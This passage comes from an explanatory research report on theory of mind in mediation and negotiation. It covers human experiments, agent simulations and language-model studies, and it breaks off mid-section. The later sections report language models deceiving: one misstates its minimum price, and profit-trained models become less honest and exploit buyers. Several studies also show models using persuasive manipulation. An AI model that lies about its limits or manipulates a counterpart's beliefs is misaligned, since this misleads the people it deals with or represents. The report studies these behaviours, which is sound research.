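| Pairs that made peace | 49% | 46% | 40% | 78% |

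The computer roughly doubled honesty among weak players, but peace was no more common than with direct messages. One reason is that many weak players still claimed to be strong. As a result, both players reported being strong more often than if everyone had been honest, and so the computer quit more often.

The other main reason, when half of the players were strong, was that strong players turned down equal splits. Those who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50-point offers they received. Casella and colleagues prove that under the plan, any lying, however rare, makes refusal the better choice for an honest strong player. For example, if one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player who is offered 50 points can expect about 50.3 from fighting, even if other strong players accept such offers. Fighting becomes more attractive still once strong players expect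 each other to refuse.

When a third of the players were strong, the computer followed a different plan and never offered 50 to a strong player who had been honest. But some strong players hid their strength and then rejected the poor offers that followed. They lost nothing by doing this, since a strong player gets 70 from a weak one whether they make peace or fight.

More than nine in ten strong players and nearly two thirds of weak ones lost less than 5% compared with the best strategy against the others in their session, so the players weren't choosing at random. Small departures from the best strategy reduced each player's payoff only slightly but together led to many more wars.

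The experiment shows that a mediator needs no theory of mind to make people more honest, since the computer had none, but it doesn't show that theory of mind is useless to a mediator. The human mediators did worse than the computer, but they were untrained, had no reputation to protect, and earned the most when both sides accepted their recommendation. When both sides reported being strong, the human mediators tended to suggest a settlement more often than the plan called for, especially when strong players were rarer.

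Real mediation can work much better than this. Fanning cites a 1991 study of child custody disputes, in which Emery and colleagues found that families randomly selected for mediation settled 89% of cases out of court, compared with 28% in the control group. Those mediators could do much more than the computer, such as calming people down and acknowledging their grievances, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from managing what each side believed.

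### Announcing the deal

After the seller and the buyer have each privately accepted 70, the seller must turn away another customer and the buyer must stop looking at other cars. Neither wants to act unless the other will too.

A mediator who only carries private messages can end up relaying confirmations endlessly. The mediator tells the seller that the buyer has accepted, then tells the buyer that the seller knows, then tells the seller that the buyer knows she knows. Koessler describes the standard version of this problem, in which two generals will win only if they attack together, but their messengers may not get through. However many confirmations arrive, whoever sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived. The generals therefore never reach common knowledge, and if each insists on certainty, they never attack.

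A public announcement solves the problem in one step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each know that their teacher will be late but may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says aloud that the teacher will be late, they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. A mediator can likewise bring the parties into one room and say, "You have both agreed to 70."

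A deal can rest on common knowledge without anyone needing high-order theory of mind. The seller only needs to see that the buyer heard the announcement too, which is a first-order thought at most.

The parties may not need full common knowledge. Koessler notes that if messengers are reliable enough, the generals can almost always coordinate with a single message. One general attacks after sending it, and the other after receiving it. A buyer and a seller who exchange a signed contract and a deposit are probably sure enough of each other to go ahead.

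### Do mediators deceive?

Some of what a mediator does in private looks like deception. If mediators had to deceive the parties to do their job, mediation would need at least as many orders of belief attribution as that deception, and the hypothesis would be partly true by definition.

The parties and their lawyers do try to mislead each other. Plaintiff Magazine's *The truth about deception in mediation* lists lawyers' techniques, including hiding their bottom line, inflating their demands and claiming to lack the authority to settle. Direct evidence that mediators mislead the parties is much harder to find. Coben (2015), in *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial*, accuses many mediators of dismissing facts too quickly in the rush to settle, and complains that mediation textbooks treat truth as if it didn't exist. Such carelessness could leave people with false beliefs even if the mediator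 never lies to them.

A mediator who keeps the seller's limit secret isn't deceiving the buyer on the traditional definition, because the secret doesn't give the buyer a false belief. The plan in the war game is also honest. A strong side that is offered 50 doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, but it knows the plan and can work out the correct odds. Fanning's mediator sometimes says nothing when both sides have accepted, which can be honest for the same reason if the parties know that this may happen.

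The warning to the manufacturer is a harder case. If the mediator presents it as a personal opinion so that the manufacturer will think the supplier never made a threat, the mediator is trying to cause a false belief about the supplier's intentions. This is second-order deception, even if everything the mediator says is true. A mediator who gives the warning without naming its source, and doesn't mind if the manufacturer guesses it, isn't deceiving anyone.

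Mediators can also tell ordinary lies. Suppose the buyer has privately admitted that he would pay 80, and the mediator tells the seller, "He won't go above 65." This takes two orders of belief attribution, like a party's lie about its own limit. The lie might speed up a deal at 65, but it could prevent one if the lowest price the seller would accept were 68.

A mediator can therefore use deception, but the job doesn't require it. The skills still overlap, because a mediator who can predict what the buyer will infer about the seller's limit from a suggested price could also choose a price that misleads the buyer about that limit. Someone who mediates by managing what each side believes about the other already has enough theory of mind to lie about a limit.

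## Does deeper reasoning help negotiators more to agree or to deceive?

People who bargain for themselves also gain from predicting what the other side will infer. They can use this to find a deal that suits both sides, or to mislead the other side and take more. Because researchers can't set a person's order of belief attribution, they can instead build software negotiators of a fixed order, have them bargain thousands of times, and see how much each extra order helps. Much of this work uses a board game called Colored Trails.

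### The trading game

*Negotiating with other minds*, by de Weerd and colleagues, uses a two-player version of the game on a board of 25 tiles, each in one of five colours. Each player starts on the centre tile with four random chips in those five colours. Each has a goal tile at least three steps away, and neither knows the other's goal. To step onto a tile, a player hands in a chip of its colour. Each step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and each leftover chip earns 50.

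Players take turns proposing how to divide their eight chips. The other player can accept, make a counter-offer or walk away. If either player walks away, both keep the chips they started with. Both players lose one point for each offer made.

Like the hidden limit in the car sale, the hidden goal determines which trades a player would accept. But every deal on the car created the same total gain of 20, while some trades in Colored Trails create far more than others, because a chip worth 50 points to one player can be worth 600 to another who needs it for the last step. A good negotiator can therefore increase the total as well as bargain over how to divide it.

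### How the agents reason

A zero-order agent remembers which offers its partners have accepted. It almost never sees the same board twice, so it groups offers only by how many chips it would give and how many it would receive.

Suppose the agent can get within one step of its goal with two grey chips left over, and needs a white chip to finish. This position is worth 300 points. Giving two greys for one white would bring it to 800 points, and giving one grey for two whites would bring it to 900. If partners have accepted 220 out of 250 offers of two chips for one, the agent puts the chance of success at 88% and expects to gain 440 points on average. The greedier offer would gain 600 points if accepted, so it is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 73%. The agent can make this calculation without considering what its partner wants.

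During a game, the agent lowers its estimates when its partner refuses an offer or asks for particular colours. De Weerd and colleagues call the rate of this adjustment the agent's learning speed, a number from 0 to 1. An agent with a learning speed of 0 repeats the same offer until its partner proposes something acceptable, so an agent with a low learning speed concedes slowly.

A first-order agent also tries to work out its partner's goal. If the partner offers a grey chip for a black one, the agent rules out every goal for which that trade would leave the partner no better off. It also doubts any goal for which the partner could have proposed something better. In one example, the trade would gain the partner 600 points if its goal were the bottom right tile, but only 50 if it were the bottom left tile, for which a different trade would have gained 150. The agent concludes that the bottom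 right is much more likely. It then predicts the partner's reply to each possible offer by working out what a zero-order agent with that goal would do.

A second-order agent considers what its own offers reveal. In another example, a first-order partner could rule out five of the agent's possible goals after one offer, but only two after another. The agent might make the more revealing offer to help its partner propose a trade that suits both, or the less revealing one to keep its partner guessing. It could also make an offer that points to the wrong goal. It picks whichever offer it expects to score best, honest or not. In this model, showing a partner what you want takes the same number of orders as misleading them about it.

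### What each order buys

De Weerd and colleagues paired agents of every order from zero to two and varied their learning speeds. After 200 practice games, each pairing played 10 runs of 1,000 games. The researchers excluded games in which an agent could reach its goal without trading.

Pairs of zero-order agents did surprisingly well. When both had a learning speed of about 0.2, they gained over 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 turns. But each could get more by conceding more slowly than the other. If both stopped conceding, each repeated offers that the other refused, and the talks failed. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had cooperated. They infer that natural selection would eventually drive zero-order negotiators to this breakdown, though they did not simulate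 an evolving population.

In Colored Trails, a first-order agent could keep talks from breaking down when a stubborn zero-order partner made the first offer. It worked out what the partner would accept and settled for a small gain, while the partner gained more. In the purely competitive games that de Weerd and colleagues simulated in 2013, by contrast, first-order agents clearly beat zero-order ones.

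Part of this disadvantage arises because each agent assumes that its partner learns as fast as it does. A first-order agent that learns fast therefore expects its partner to lose hope quickly, and makes generous offers to keep it negotiating. A first-order agent with a learning speed of 0.4 or less makes the opposite mistake. If it has to open against a zero-order partner, it expects the partner to be so stubborn that it quits before making an offer. People who can tell a patient opponent from an impatient one might avoid both errors.

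Two first-order agents had the largest combined gain when both conceded quickly, but each had a reason to slow down to a learning speed of about 0.2, which reduced that gain.

Second-order agents did no better than first-order ones against a zero-order partner. Against a first-order partner, they usually took the larger share, regardless of who made the first offer or how fast each agent learned. When two second-order agents negotiated with each other, they divided the gains about evenly. The learning speed that was best for each was also best for the pair, so neither had an incentive to hold out at the other's expense.

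Even so, the best joint score of second-order pairs was lower than that of zero-order pairs, partly because second-order pairs took longer to agree. Second-order agents often opened with an offer they expected their partner to refuse, hoping for a better counter-offer. De Weerd and colleagues had predicted that joint scores would rise with each order but found no evidence of this. Second-order reasoning made cooperation stable, but zero-order agents could cooperate at least as well while both were willing to concede.

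### People at the same table

De Weerd and colleagues then had 27 students play 24 games each against software agents, eight with each order of agent. The students knew their partner was a computer, but not that its order would change. They had a minute for each decision, and a game ended after at most six offers.

| Computer's order | Students' score compared with the computer's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 points higher |
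| 1 | 50 points lower |
| 2 | No significant difference |

Students and second-order agents also tended to reach the most efficient deals, meaning those closest to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing. Deals with first-order agents tended to be the least efficient.

A third-order agent estimated how the students were reasoning by comparing their offers with those that agents of order zero, one and two would have made. The students' offers looked more like second-order reasoning when the computer also used second-order reasoning, and this change appeared within a few games. People may therefore reason more deeply when their partner does, even without being told to.

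However, an offer can look like the result of second-order reasoning when it isn't. De Weerd and colleagues also chose games in which their simulations predicted different outcomes for different orders of reasoning, so second-order reasoning may matter less in everyday bargaining.

### One offer each

The value of each order of theory of mind changes when nobody can make a counter-offer. In the three-player version of Colored Trails, two bidders each propose a trade to a third player, who accepts whichever is better for her or refuses both. All three players can see each other's goals. The third player doesn't need theory of mind, but each bidder has to offer her a better deal than his rival does.

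De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij show what second-order reasoning adds with an example in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*. Two bidders each make an offer to a third player, who picks one. One bidder thinks, "My rival knows where she wants to go", and expects the rival's offer to take her five tiles closer to her goal. If he matches that offer, he has an even chance of gaining 40 points, so he can expect 20. If he offers her enough to reach her goal, he will gain only 30, but she is sure to accept. He therefore makes the more generous offer purely out of self-interest.

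Over 10,000 boards, first-order bidders did much better than zero-order ones. Second-order bidders did slightly better still, but only if the rival had some theory of mind. Orders above the second brought no clear benefit.

In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) later gave the agents 1,000 games to learn from and varied how much changed between games. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, zero-order bidders learned to gain about 15 points a game against each other, and a first-order bidder gained 16.8 against a zero-order rival. When all three changed every game, the first-order bidder gained 22 and its zero-order rival gained nothing.

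That zero is weaker evidence than it looks that negotiators need at least one order, because it depends on how the zero-order agents learned. They kept a separate record for each exact combination of board, chips and goals. Since they almost never saw the same combination again, they kept asking for all the chips. The zero-order agents in the two-player game also faced a new board each time, but they grouped offers by the number of chips exchanged and traded successfully. De Weerd and colleagues also explain the difference by noting that several rounds of offers on one board give a zero-order agent more chances to learn.

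The 2022 simulations also show who benefits from deeper reasoning. On the unchanging board, two zero-order bidders gained 15.0 points each and the third player gained 21.4, for a total of 51.4. With two second-order bidders, the total rose to 56.9. The third player's gain rose to 28.1, while the bidders' gains fell slightly, to 14.4 each. A third order helped the bidder who used it but didn't increase the third player's gain or the total. The group therefore stopped benefiting after the second order, while the individual bidder still benefited from a third. We would expect the reverse if agreement needed more orders than getting ahead. But all goals were visible, so the third-order bidders had little to lie about and were instead outguessing a rival.

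### Permission to lie

Brok (2023), in *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting*, tested lying directly by returning to the two-player game with hidden goals and letting agents attach a message to any offer, naming a tile as their goal. There were five kinds of agent. Zero-order agents sent messages at random, and about a fifth of these were false. First-order and second-order agents each came in two kinds, one that could only name its true goal and one that could also name a false one.

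In one game, a second-order agent names the wrong tile as its goal and asks for a pink chip it would need to get there. Its partner believes the message, decides that the pink chip is valuable, and keeps it. To make up for this, the partner offers more chips of another colour. The liar accepts, reaches its real goal, and has a chip left over.

Second-order agents that were allowed to lie did so in about 56% of their messages, while first-order agents with the same freedom sent false messages 91% of the time. Brok calls the first-order agents' false messages "misleading" instead of lies, because a first-order agent can't think about what its partner will believe its goal is. It only tries to change which offers its partner expects it to accept, like a seller who wants the buyer to expect that any offer under 75 will fail.

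The table shows the average gain in points per game. The second column covers only boards where at least one player could gain without hurting the other. The third comes from a separate run in which agents could not send messages.

| Agent | All boards | Boards with room to improve | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | 149 | 193 | 157 |
| First-order, honest | 176 | 229 | 178 |
| First-order, free to mislead | 177 | 231 | – |
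| Second-order, honest | 191 | 239 | 192 |
| Second-order, free to lie | 187 | 240 | – |

Across all boards, agents scored significantly higher with each extra order, but permission to send false messages did not significantly raise their scores. With 10,000 scores for each kind of agent, a benefit of about ten points would have shown up. Homayun (2018), in *Negotiating with Deceptive Agents in Mixed-Motive Interaction Environments using Theory of Mind*, had expected higher orders to raise an agent's payoff by letting it look further ahead and deceive. Higher orders did raise the payoff in Brok's games, but not because agents could state a false goal.

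This is even more surprising because the game's rules favoured lying. Agents with theory of mind believed any message that fitted what they already knew, and a liar who was found out lost only its credibility for the rest of that game. Brok suggests that lying failed to pay because an agent that doesn't know its partner's goal can't tell which false claim would be useful. The second-order agents' behaviour fits this explanation. Those that moved second, and so had already seen an offer, attached false messages to 29% of their offers, compared with 19% for those that moved first.

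The honest agents were honest only in their messages, so the experiment doesn't show that deception is useless. A second-order agent can still mislead its partner with an offer, and some of its advantage may come from doing so. Measuring how much would require testing second-order agents that can reveal their goals through offers but never disguise them.

Brok's figures also show that agents needed little theory of mind to find some deal, and that the extra orders mostly affected how good the deal was. Both players could gain from a trade on 55% of the boards, and on those boards they agreed to one 97% of the time. A zero-order agent took part in 9 of the 25 pairings. Even if all the failures had happened in those pairings, about nine in ten of their possible deals would still have gone through.

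### When one side reasons further

Brok's agents gained little from lying to partners who could usually reason to a similar depth. Deception can be worthwhile when the two sides differ more in reasoning depth, which also raises the question of how many orders of belief attribution a potential victim needs.

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) describes simulated societies in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception. Successful strategies spread, and neither side stays ahead for good. Investigators dominate when their theory of mind is one level above the deceivers', which gives deceivers a reason to go higher. The order a deceiver needs therefore depends on the target. Similarly, a mediator who has to see through the parties' bluffs would need more orders the more deeply the parties plan them. This is the simulations' best support for the idea that mediation comes after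 deception.

But a potential victim may be able to resist a deception without understanding it. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies a repeated ultimatum game. In each round, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A proposer who can predict what the other will infer from each offer can steer those inferences and keep more of the money. The victim can't work out the plan because it models other people's thinking to a lower depth than the proposer does.

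(Alon and colleagues count depth differently. Their depth-0 player already infers what the other side wants, which is first-order here, and their depth-1 player tracks that inference, which is second-order.)

The proposed solution is to give the shallower player an alarm. The player compares the offers it receives with those it would expect from any opponent it can imagine. If they don't fit, it stops trusting its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing offers even when accepting would leave it better off. The deeper player can foresee this, but the threat still limits how much it can exploit the shallower player. In the simulations, the alarm led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation.

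A mediator could use a similar alarm. If the seller claims a limit of 75 but keeps coming back to discuss offers of 65, the mediator can stop relying on the claim without working out why she made it. But an alarm that is too sensitive will detect deception where there is none, and deeper reasoning can cause the same problem. Alon reports in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that too much theory of mind can produce something like paranoia, in which an agent sees plots in innocent behaviour.

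### From bargaining to mediating

Experiments with people suggest that one order of belief attribution can be enough to find a deal that others miss. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), Adam Galinsky and colleagues had people negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer couldn't pay as much as the seller needed, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the seller was planning a long sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer would need people to run the station. Buyers told to consider what the seller was thinking found a deal more often than those who weren't, while considering the seller's feelings helped less.

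The useful thought was something like "He wants work when he gets back", which is first-order. The instructions changed what the buyers paid attention to, but probably not how many orders they could manage, so the experiment doesn't show whether second-order reasoning would have helped further. It does show that a zone of agreement can look empty until someone asks what the other side wants besides money.

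These buyers, like the agents in Colored Trails, were bargaining for themselves. None of the simulations includes a mediator, whose problem differs in ways that could make it easier or harder. Second-order agents gain part of their advantage by taking a larger share from first-order partners, but a neutral mediator has no share of its own. A mediator who knew both players' goals could go through the possible divisions of the eight chips and propose the one with the highest total. This would require first-order attribution about two people, or none if the players had written down their goals.

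The difficulty for a mediator is learning the negotiators' goals. If Brok's second-order agents treated a mediator as they treated each other, those allowed to lie would give a false goal more than half the time, even though lying gained them nothing on average. The mediator would then need either enough theory of mind to correct their answers or a rule that gave them no reason to lie, as in Myerson's plan for weak and strong traders.

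## How deeply do language models reason about belief, and how well do they deceive?

Researchers programmed each software negotiator in Colored Trails with a specific order of belief attribution. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such setting. They learn from text, so researchers have to use their answers, their play in games and their inner workings to infer how well they handle nested beliefs.

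### Stories with nested beliefs

Most tests are stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2024, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. But small changes to a story could make the models fail. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman made changes such as giving the bag transparent sides, and found many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original story but failed the altered one. Later work showed that many of these errors disappeared when the story made explicit that people can see through a transparent bag, so part of the problem was understanding transparent bags rather than reasoning about beliefs.

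Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched adults on higher-order questions, which looked like a much bigger step. Their hardest statements were at the sixth order of intentionality, which should be fifth-order by this report's count. But You and colleagues re-examined the test and counted those statements as only third- or fourth-order, because the original count included mental-state verbs that were side by side rather than nested. Of the 21 true statements with at least three nested mental states, ten came from stories that state the nested thought outright. No statement had an effective order above three, where effective order is the number of different events needed to settle the chain of beliefs.

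HopToM (You et al.) is a stricter test. Each story was written from a plan of who would know what, so that a question about four nested beliefs depends on four different events. The test has 200 questions at each order from first to fifth, and models have to give their own answers instead of picking from a list. The table shows the percentage they got right.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
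| **Answering at once** | | | | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33 | 42.5 | 16 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14 |
| **Average of the four models** | | | | | |
| Answering at once | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
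| Extended reasoning switched on | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| With a lookup program (HopTrace) | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

(The step-by-step and HopTrace rows cover only the half of the questions based on prose stories. The rest use scripted dialogues.)

The scores for immediate answers are a poor measure of what the models can do with time to think. Extended reasoning raised the average fourth-order score from 20% to 60.5%. These results give no reason to think that fourth- or fifth-order questions are beyond the models' abilities.

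### Does a higher order mean a harder question?

People find questions harder as the order of belief rises. In a small pilot by You and colleagues, participants got a third of the HopToM questions right overall but only about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' because the participants couldn't reread the stories.

The order of a question only roughly predicts how hard it is for models. Average scores for immediate answers hardly changed between second and third order, and two of the four models did better at third. Two also did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. You et al. suspect that the rise at fifth order is partly luck. The answer to a fifth-order question in HopToM always goes back to one of the story's earliest events, so a model that just names an early location will sometimes be right.

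The HopTrace row suggests why high orders are hard for models. There, the model reads the story once and lists each event, who saw it and who knew that they saw it. A few lines of conventional code then look up the answer for each chain of names. With this help, fifth-order questions became easier than second-order ones. When the researchers gave the code an accurate list, it answered all 90 questions in a subset correctly. Much of the difficulty of a high order therefore seems to lie in picking out the right event for each chain.

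When two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, got a second-order question (what A thinks B believes) wrong, they usually gave B's own belief. Most of the children's errors in Arslan and colleagues' study were of the same kind.

A story can also be hard for a model even when its questions require few orders of belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites ExploreToM, a test in which GPT-4o scored only 9% on stories chosen to trip it up. But You and colleagues audited a published sample of ExploreToM's second-order questions and found an average effective order of just 1.07. The difficulty seems to come mostly from keeping track of people entering, leaving, talking and moving things.

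### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues examined how two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, compute their answers to first-order false-belief questions. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice watches the move in one version and has already left in the other. The researchers took the output of one attention head, a small component of the model, from one version and inserted it while the model processed the other. They measured how far this shifted the model's answer about where Alice would go.

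One group of heads tracked whether Alice's belief was out of date, and another, mostly in later layers, retrieved the location. The researchers then replaced Alice with a photograph taken before or after the truck moved, and asked what the photograph showed. They also tested Python code, where `b` keeps its old value after an item in `a` changes if `b = a.copy()`, but not if `b = a`. In Qwen, largely the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs.

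The signal also transferred between tasks. A signal taken from the photograph questions shifted the model's answers about Alice slightly more than one taken from belief questions, and a signal from code had about three quarters as much effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The belief signal had 68% as much effect on photograph questions as the photograph signal did, and 36% as much effect on code as the code signal did.

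In this report's terms, the photograph and code tasks are zero-order because they involve no mental states. A model can therefore pass a first-order test with a mechanism that it also uses for zero-order tasks. The distinction between zero and first order may matter more in people, because one brain region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though researchers dispute how to interpret this.

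The finding makes order a weaker measure of a model's ability. Order describes the content of a thought or question, so we can still use it to compare the demands of a lie and a mediator's task. But calling a model "second-order" may not describe anything inside it, and two models may reach the same score in different ways.

Sahin and colleagues tested only simple first-order stories. A second-order question requires the model to track which character has an outdated belief about another character's belief, and they don't know whether the same heads do that. They also can't rule out that the models have other parts specialised for beliefs.

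### Acting on beliefs

Answering a question about someone's belief is different from using it. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. An obvious choice in this kind of situation is known as a Schelling point. Each player had a profession. A baker and a sailor, for instance, might see the words "oven", "anchor", "salt" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

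- If each knows the other's job, they should choose "salt", which has something to do with both.
- If only the baker knows the other's job, they should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of ovens.
- If neither knows, they should choose "time", the common word that has nothing to do with either job.

Both players learned from the instructions who knew what, and that the other player knew this too. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose well nearly every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other 13 models did so in only 20–30% of games. When neither player knew the other's job, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if told to think about the other player's knowledge, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

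The last situation was the hardest, but the order of belief attribution doesn't explain why. The baker needs the first-order thought "She doesn't know I'm a baker", and he needs the same thought when only he knows the other's job. The models usually failed because at least one player chose the word for its own profession, as if the other player knew what that was. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be somewhat inflated, because it was the only leading commercial model in the test and had also generated the scenarios.

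In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. Players gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat. With each extra level, the average score per round fell by about 0.03 points for people and by 0.23 for a DeepSeek model, but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5, which outscored people at every level. Beating the level-2 program by reasoning takes roughly second-order attribution, so GPT-5 did best against the opponent that demanded the most. One possible reason is that each program followed a fixed rule, and a deeper rule needn't be harder to predict once a player has worked it out.

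Sohail and colleagues also had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 played like an employee who considers what the employer expects her to do. The researchers call this second-order because they count the employee's own belief, but this report counts it as first-order. GPT-4.1 played more like an employee who just repeats whatever has worked before. When the researchers added one line telling it to predict the employer's move before choosing, its play fitted the first-order pattern and its earnings rose by half, to about the human level.

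### Lying to a burglar, and spotting a white lie

Research on deception by order in language models goes back to 2024, when Thilo Hagendorff gave them first-order and second-order deception tasks. Keller and Eisenmann report that he found larger models such as GPT-4 capable of deceptive strategies, for example when a burglar asks where to find something valuable. Sending the burglar to the wrong room requires a first-order thought about what he will believe. If he expects a lie, the model has to name the right room to mislead him. This also requires only a first-order thought, as in the children's coin game, although researchers usually call it second-order deception.

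*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand other people's lies. Its 100 conversations contain white lies, such as someone turning down an invitation by inventing a dinner reservation. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the second-order belief questions correctly. But when asked to list everyone in the conversation who could have seen through the lie, it was right less than 9% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the format, because the belief questions were multiple choice and the lists weren't. People scored above 85% on every kind of question.

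The nine models in that study are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The gap is still a reason not to predict how well a model handles lies from its score on belief questions. A liar needs to know who could expose the lie, and GPT-4o was bad at working that out even when it could say what each person believed.

### Lying about a limit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the car sale. Two copies of a model bargained over cheap goods such as a bag of rice. In each of up to six rounds, they made offers as in the double auction and sent each other a message. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was possible every time, and the copies nearly always made one.

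Another model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation and scored both parties from 0 to 4. For honesty about one's own limit, 0 meant lying outright, 1 meant misleading with technically true statements, 2 meant keeping quiet without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even to one's own disadvantage. For credulity, 0 meant ignoring what the other party claimed, 2 meant weighing it critically, and 4 meant trusting it completely. The table shows the average scores for conversations where, as in the car sale, each party knew only its own limit and the possible range of the other's.

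| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's honesty | Seller's credulity | Buyer's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.70 | 1.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.35 | 1.66 | 1.88 | 2.05 |

Every model was less honest as a seller than as a buyer. In other games, where one party knew both limits, that party's honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, while the other party became more trusting, with credulity between 2.25 and 2.69.

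In one game, a seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A person who planned that lie would need second-order attribution, like the car seller who says "I can't go below 75." But a model could also make the claim because sellers in its training data often do, which would be zero-order. The honesty scores don't show which explanation is right, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat words like "lying" as metaphors when they apply them to models.

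Negotiators did not get better deals by knowing more and misleading the other side. In all five models, the party that knew both limits got the smaller share. When the seller was the informed party, Claude Sonnet 4.6's split of the gains would put the price of our car at about 66, below the midpoint of 70. The uninformed party, not knowing the other's limit, often opened with a price beyond it, which worked like a tough opening bid. The informed party made softer offers and conceded more. Agents in Brok's simulations also gained nothing on average from being allowed to lie about their goals.

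The exact scores depend on the judge. When a second model, GLM 5.2, rescored the conversations, it ranked the experiments in almost the same order but recorded more outright lies. In the only human check, one of the researchers reviewed 20 games.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. They didn't reward deception, but honesty scores fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. One version of the trained seller charged so much that untrained buyers lost money on average. The training reinforces whatever has worked before, similar to how the car seller learned her lucky phrase. The result shows that a model can become more deceptive without anyone teaching it to reason at a higher order, though the training may have drawn on some understanding of buyers it already had.

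When the researchers blocked its messages, the trained buyer no longer got lower prices. The trained seller still got high prices without messages, but it closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%.

### Persuading a sceptic

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a kind of persuasion that works by admitting to some dishonesty. In one scenario, Alice wants Bob, a farmer, to try vertical farming. She knows whether it would work on his farm, but he doesn't. He thinks he has an 80% chance of gaining 1 unit of profit and a 20% chance of losing 5, so he expects to lose 0.2 on average and refuses.

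Suppose Alice tells him that she always recommends vertical farming when it would work and also recommends it 30% of the time when it wouldn't. Out of 100 farms like his, she would recommend it to the 80 where it works and to 6 where it doesn't. If he believes her, her recommendation means an average gain of

(80 × 1 − 6 × 5) / 86 ≈ 0.58,

so he should accept. The weakness is that nothing forces Alice to follow the rule she describes. If Bob thinks, "She wants me to believe she rarely exaggerates", he is reasoning at second order and may decide to ignore her figures.

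The researchers tested this in a pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 30 scenarios. When both sides reasoned at first order, persuasion succeeded in 29 scenarios (97%). Against a second-order sceptic, it succeeded in only 10 (33%). Success recovered to 17 (57%) when the persuader also reasoned at second order and addressed the listener's doubts. The fall is too large to put down to chance, but the recovery is only seven scenarios and might be partly luck.

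Listeners in a separate experiment were often swayed by calculations, even wrong or irrelevant ones. Among listeners who had been told how this kind of persuasion works, 80% accepted when the persuader's sums were correct, 56% when the sums were wrong, and 75% when the numbers had nothing to do with the decision.

In the pilot, the persuader's extra order did no harm against a listener who reasoned only at first order. A persuader may lose nothing by answering doubts that the listener doesn't have, whereas Kongming's campfires would have failed against a general who reasoned less deeply.

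## How well do language models find agreements, as parties and as mediators?

Two language models that bargain over a price, each given only its own limit, usually reach a deal when one is possible. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models negotiate over goods from Craigslist and Amazon, in every combination of buyer and seller. They ran 10,000 negotiations with a zone of agreement and 5,000 without one, and the models weren't told which were which. The models had ten rounds to exchange messages and formal offers, and could look up past prices.

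When a zone of possible agreement existed, about 94% of negotiations ended in a deal. The last two columns of the table apply each model's average share of the gains to the car sale, where the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 80.

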